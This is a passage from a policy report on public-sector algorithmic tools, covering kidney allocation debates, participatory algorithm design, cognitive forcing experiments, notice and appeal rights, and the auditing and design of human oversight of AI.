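The court's own committee prepared the draft, and it was not acting because defendants had refused such tools. Lawyers were best placed to comment. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that an association of Supreme Court advocates urged caution about AI in the courts. Someone awaiting a bail hearing was much less likely to respond. If the rules take effect, they will protect defendants from a kind of tool, but they will not show whether defendants object to it.

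### Why agencies keep or drop a tool

| Case | Could those affected find out about the tool? | Official reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British asylum summaries | Claimants are not told | Caseworkers decide | In use |
| US immigration enforcement | Partly, from a public inventory | Staff don't rely fully on the output | In use |
| Oregon child protection | Yes, from press reports | To reduce disparities | Dropped after about four years |
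| Amsterdam welfare checks | Yes, and an advisory council objected | Bias, and no better than caseworkers | Dropped after a pilot |
| Indian courts | Yes, from a public consultation | Judging belongs to judges | Ban proposed |

None of these authorities cited a lack of acceptance by those affected as a reason. Those that kept their tools said that people make the final decision, and those that dropped them cited bias or poor results.

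An AI tool can stay in use without the acceptance of those affected. The Home Office has used the summaries for seven months, and the country information tool for more than a year, without asking claimants.

The cases seem to fit a narrower prediction better, that objections stop a tool when the objectors know about it and can put pressure on whoever controls it. Asylum seekers don't know about the summaries, and most can't vote in British general elections. Critics of Homeland Security know a good deal about its tools but have little power over the department. In Oregon, reporters and a senator could embarrass the agency. Flint also fits, since residents knew about the pipe-finding tool, the city government needed their votes, and they got rid of the tool even though it worked. Amsterdam fits less well, because people who knew about the tool and had an official voice still failed to prevent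 the pilot.

Power may not be the whole explanation, however. Amsterdam tested its tool publicly and published unflattering results, while the Home Office has released little. An agency willing to look for faults and admit them may also be more willing to stop using a tool, whatever the objectors do. Openness would then accompany withdrawal without being the source of the objectors' influence. The tools also differ in purpose and political importance. Immigration control is a priority in both Britain and the US, and both governments might defend those tools even against well-organised opposition.

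Oregon used its score for about four years before dropping it, so a British tool's survival for seven months is little evidence that it will last. An inspection or a court ruling could still end its use.

The cases are also a poor sample, because journalists and campaigners publicized them. They leave out tools that nobody has noticed, that people accepted without complaint, or that an agency quietly abandoned when staff didn't like them. A proper test would take every tool on a public register, record whether the people affected were told, and follow each tool for several years. But Britain's register is incomplete. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told WIRED that her team had found 11 high-risk AI systems in government use that were not on it.

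## What arrangements let human judgement count and give those affected a say?

Asylum seekers in Britain had no part in designing the tool that summarises their interviews, and nobody tells them when a caseworker has used it. A government could involve the people affected before it adopts a tool, change how staff work with it, and give people a way to find out that it was used and object. Researchers and public bodies have tried each of these measures, though rarely all of them together.

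### Ten years of argument over a kidney formula

The formula that ranks American patients for kidneys from dead donors came out of one of the most thorough attempts to involve people in designing an algorithm. It follows published rules rather than learning from data, so its moral choices are fairly easy to see. David Robinson, who studied the formula's revision, described it in a talk for Data & Society, a New York research institute. Surgeons, nurses, patients, donors and officials argued for about ten years before the new formula took effect in December 2014. Patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the board seats at the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules.

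The network seriously considered three proposals:

| Proposal | Who would get the kidneys | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant | Whoever would gain the most extra years of life | The network dropped it after patients and others objected |
| 20/80 | The best fifth of kidneys would go to the patients likely to live longest, and the rest to people close to the donor's age | The network dropped it after the government objected |
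| 2014 formula | The same rule for the best fifth, with the rest going mostly by waiting time | The network adopted it |

The first proposal for allocating kidneys would have saved the most years of life. But a separate organisation simulated its effects and found that people in their twenties would have received 23 per cent of kidneys instead of 7, while the share for people in their fifties would have roughly halved, according to *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), a transcript of a panel on Robinson's book of that name. At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected. He said he had delayed kidney failure by looking after himself, and the formula would penalise him for not having needed a kidney when he was younger. It could do the same to his daughters, who had inherited the disease.

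Grawe didn't dispute the simulation, but he and others rejected the option that did best on the measured outcome because they thought it unfair. The second proposal failed mainly for legal reasons. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the government thought the proposal would break the law against age discrimination.

The process also fixed a less obvious unfairness in how waiting time was counted. The count used to start when a doctor put the patient on the list, which favoured people who saw specialists early. It now starts when the patient begins dialysis, even if they join the list later. The gap between racial groups in how quickly listed patients get a transplant narrowed after the change.

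There was little debate about other kinds of unfairness. The local zone where a patient was listed affected their chance of a kidney more than any other factor that shouldn't have mattered, yet Robinson found hardly any discussion of it in thousands of pages of records. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone less sick there. Within days, the courts forced the network to replace the zones with circles around each donor's hospital. The debate was also about people already on the list, so it did little for those who never got onto it.

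This kind of participation takes a lot of money and time. Someone has to produce simulations and plain-language summaries, and patients have to read them and travel to meetings. Robinson suspects that the patients who can attend a community meeting on a Tuesday evening are mostly those with better access to care. In his account, years of argument wore people down until they accepted an imperfect compromise that they had helped to make, though he doesn't claim that everyone agreed in the end. Such acceptance is weaker than approval, but most people affected by a risk score haven't been able to give even that.

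Later attempts have involved patients less. In 2022 the network asked people to compare pairs of patient profiles, to help set the weights for another kidney formula. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part, of whom 65 per cent worked in transplant hospitals, 10 per cent were patients and 1 per cent came from the general public or other groups. Participants gave the most weight to urgent need among patients who could no longer have dialysis, and the least to living near the donor's hospital. Larkin warns that the overall results lean towards the professionals' views, and also gives results that weight each group equally.

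During a 2025 consultation on that formula, one participant said it closely resembled the life-years model that the community had already rejected (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, 2025). The network paused the project that July (OPTN committee summary, 2025).

### Letting people's models vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a more direct method with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to places such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose what was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations.

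The researchers recruited 23 people from the charity's staff, volunteers, food donors and recipient organisations. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers used the answers to train a model of their preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then choose whether the model or the rule should represent them. Of the 15 who finished, ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rule. One manager preferred his rule even though it predicted his answers less well (76 per cent against 90), because he thought policy should come from principles.

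For each donation, every model ranks all possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. If one model ranks a shelter first, a pantry second and a youth club third, and another ranks the pantry first, the youth club second and the shelter third, the pantry wins with three points, followed by the shelter with two and the youth club with one. Nearly all participants thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

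The researchers ran the system on 1,760 past donations. The half of recipient organisations that received least would have got about 20 per cent of donations, compared with 5 per cent when staff allocated them. More food would have gone to poorer areas, and the typical trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. This shows that the algorithm could be fairer than busy staff without extra driving. But Lee and colleagues didn't compare it with an algorithm that experts had designed alone, so we can't tell whether participation made it fairer.

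All the participants said that the inclusive process made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. But they had spent up to a year helping to build the algorithm, so their views may not represent those of people who hadn't. One volunteer trusted the charity less after discovering that its staff gave little weight to poverty. All but one of the participants were white, and the people who would eat the food took no part. The researchers explain that these people usually didn't know where the food came from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

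Other projects give people a say over the weights without modelling each person. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a scheme for sharing out a public budget in which participants voted, before the algorithm ran, on how it should balance individual votes against shared values. A county could hold a similar vote on how to balance missed children against needless investigations.

Helping to build an AI system doesn't give people control over it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) combined models from many contributors, but the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves. Asking people only for preferences also limits what they can say. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* argues, from the case of assigning pupils to schools, that such methods can hold back social justice. A parent can rank the schools on offer but can't use the ranking to say that none is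 good enough. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of consultations that change nothing.

### Making people think before they see the answer

An agency that has an AI tool can try to stop staff from accepting the tool's output too easily. Researchers have tested "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept an AI's answer. In a Harvard experiment, 199 online participants tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times in four. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

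| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice immediately | Advice after a click, a wait or a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think reduced the damage from wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Answering before seeing the AI's advice worked no better than simply waiting for it. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who most trusted the AI or wanted to keep using it tended to do worst when it was wrong. An agency that chose a design by asking staff which they liked might therefore choose a less safe one.

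There is also little sign that doctors are more accurate when they make their own diagnosis before consulting AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, those who diagnosed cases first did not differ significantly in accuracy from those who used the AI from the start.

Recording a first answer may even make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that the person adopted the AI's answer fell by 42 per cent, whether or not the AI was right. One more point of confidence would therefore lower an even chance of switching to about 37 per cent. The study had only 27 participants, and the analysis doesn't show that recording the answer caused the stubbornness.

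Explanations have a mixed record. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants rightly followed or rightly rejected 61.8 per cent of the advice. Adding a written explanation and giving separate advice on the photographs and specifications raised this to 66.9 per cent, but did not make participants better at telling right advice from wrong. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the person, in experiments with 474 people on finding routes and correcting text. It recommends them where following bad advice would be especially harmful.

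In that study, people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more from the explanations. Such people also benefited more from cognitive forcing in the Harvard work, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. This is awkward for a public service because claimants can't choose their official, and the safeguard may work worst with the officials who need it most.

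### Time, colleagues and better information

Officials need enough time to judge each case, and a prompt on a screen cannot make up for a lack of it. An official who spends ninety seconds on each file can get through 280 in a seven-hour day. At ten minutes each, she could get through only 42, so the office would need nearly seven times as many officials. Few offices would pay for this in every case. They could give more time to cases where the official and the tool disagree, but then cases where both make the same mistake would get the least attention.

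Group discussion also takes a lot of time, because five people work on one decision. All the Colorado teams discussed their cases, so we can't tell from the trial what discussion added. Workers in Douglas County used their discussions to explain away scores they disagreed with. A quick precaution would be to have each person write down a view before anyone speaks, though neither county tested this.

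The person can also contribute information that the tool lacks, as the Colorado workers did with the caller's allegation. One of the food charity's staff valued human dispatchers because they know things like which recipient makes peach pies. This is more promising than asking someone to check an AI that has read the same file, and it fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people gain more when they and the AI handle different parts of a task. The advantage may not last, because a current language model could read a transcript of the hotline call. A county would then have to decide whether better predictions were worth losing an independent source of judgement.

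### Notice and a way to object

In the discussion that Hendrix transcribed, the computer scientist Deborah Raji pointed out that someone a landlord turns down may not know an algorithm was involved. A notice can tell them, but it is most useful if it also gives them information they can act on.

When the American organisations that place donated kidneys worry that one will go to waste, they sometimes skip down the ranking to a hospital that will take it quickly. Ladin and Kulkarni, in *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making*, write that this practice grew from 2 to 20 per cent of kidney transplants within a few years, and that the skipped patients aren't told. If a patient learned that she kept missing out because her hospital was turning down a certain kind of kidney for her, she could say that she would accept one. Ladin and Kulkarni want to make such notice mandatory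 and give patients a chance to revise their preferences. A committee summary from OPTN (2025) mentions a narrower proposal to require notice when a patient's status on the waiting list changes.

Notices can also distress patients. Someone low on the list might receive hundreds, each mostly a reminder of another kidney she didn't get. A summary every few months explaining why she was passed over might be kinder and more useful.

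A right to challenge a decision helps only those who use it, and some errors are almost impossible to see from one case. A common formula used to estimate higher kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their place on the transplant list. No patient could have worked this out from her own result. The US transplant network eventually restored the lost waiting time to all affected Black candidates, including those who would never have appealed. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplants for Black candidates increased without reducing anyone else's.

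### Auditing the agreements

An audit that covers only the cases in which an official overrode the tool misses the errors she accepted. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. An official overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. Auditors who reviewed only those 70 overrides would find 30 mistakes and might conclude that she should trust the tool more. They would miss the 60 wrong recommendations among the 930 she accepted. A random sample of 100 of those 930 would include about six of the wrong ones.

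The auditor has to decide each sampled case again without seeing the tool's recommendation, because it may mislead her in the same way as the original decision-maker. That takes as long as deciding a new case, which is presumably why agencies do so little of it.

Having officials record their own answer before they see the AI's is useful even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when an official's answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether she relied on it or reached the same view herself. If she recorded an answer beforehand, an auditor can pick out the cases in which she changed her mind. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure based on how often people switch to the AI's answer. An official who switches from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right would get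 more cases right without the AI.

### Making oversight a job people can do

The person checking the AI also has to stay interested. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to check an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI tended to go wrong or to concentrate on borderline cases.

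The participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on what makes work satisfying, such as variety, control over one's work and manageable demands. Their advice is sensible, but they didn't test whether it helps anyone catch more errors. The advice also conflicts with the British regulator's draft guidance, which expects a review of every decision.

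In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also want organisations to assign the job to named people, train them, and give them time and real control. Otherwise, the people overseeing the system are responsible for harm they can't prevent.

Even a well-designed job may weaken the skills it requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an AI's actions all day stop paying attention and get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. New staff may never learn that work properly. Similarly, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

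Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberate pauses at important points, rotating staff between tasks, training people to notice their own fatigue, and preserving their expertise. They write mainly about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and much of their recent evidence comes from programming. Doctors and benefits officials plausibly face the same danger, but the evidence doesn't show how quickly their skills would fade or which remedy works best.

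Regular work without AI could help doctors maintain their skills, but it raises a moral problem. In the kidney diagnosis trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors did much better with AI than without it. If a hospital made its doctors diagnose every tenth patient unaided, those patients would get worse care so that later ones could have more skilful doctors. Doctors could avoid this by practising on old cases with known diagnoses, though the hospital would have to pay for their time.

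### More accurate or more acceptable?

Most experiments on cognitive forcing and explanations measure whether users get the answer right, and some measure whether they like the tool. They don't measure what the people affected by the decision think. A patient might be reassured to hear that her doctor formed a view before consulting the AI, even if this made the diagnosis no more accurate, but that is a guess. There is better evidence on acceptance for participation, though it comes mainly from people who took part. The experiment by Dong and colleagues suggested that appeals may do less for acceptance than people say.

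Telling people about an AI tool may make it less popular, because they can then object to it. That is a poor reason to keep it secret, since people can't accept a tool they haven't heard of.

Deliberation also takes time that people may not have. A kidney patient who fell ill in 2004 could have died before the fairer formula arrived. But deciding quickly can leave people with no say. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups complained that a November 2025 decision about ranking lung patients was made without consulting patients, although the network's own lung committee had unanimously opposed it. A February agenda from OPTN (2026) listed the emergency lung policy as a current priority for implementation. One compromise would be to let emergency rules expire unless the network holds a proper consultation within a fixed time.

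The hardest conflict is between the two aims, because letting staff use their judgement can undo what the people affected had agreed. The food charity's dispatchers choose from the twelve highest-ranked recipients, so a dispatcher in a hurry could keep choosing the nearest. Staff already override such an agreement in the transplant system, where about one kidney transplant in five now departs from the order of priority that patients and doctors spent ten years negotiating.

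Each departure from the ranking may be a reasonable attempt to save a kidney. But Ladin and Kulkarni point out that the share of kidneys going to waste hasn't fallen to match, and that early studies find the people who benefit tend to be white, more educated and treated at richer hospitals. Forbidding every departure would waste some kidneys, so it would be better to let the people who have a say in the ranking also decide when staff may depart from it, and to require staff to record a reason for each departure where an auditor and the skipped patients can see it.
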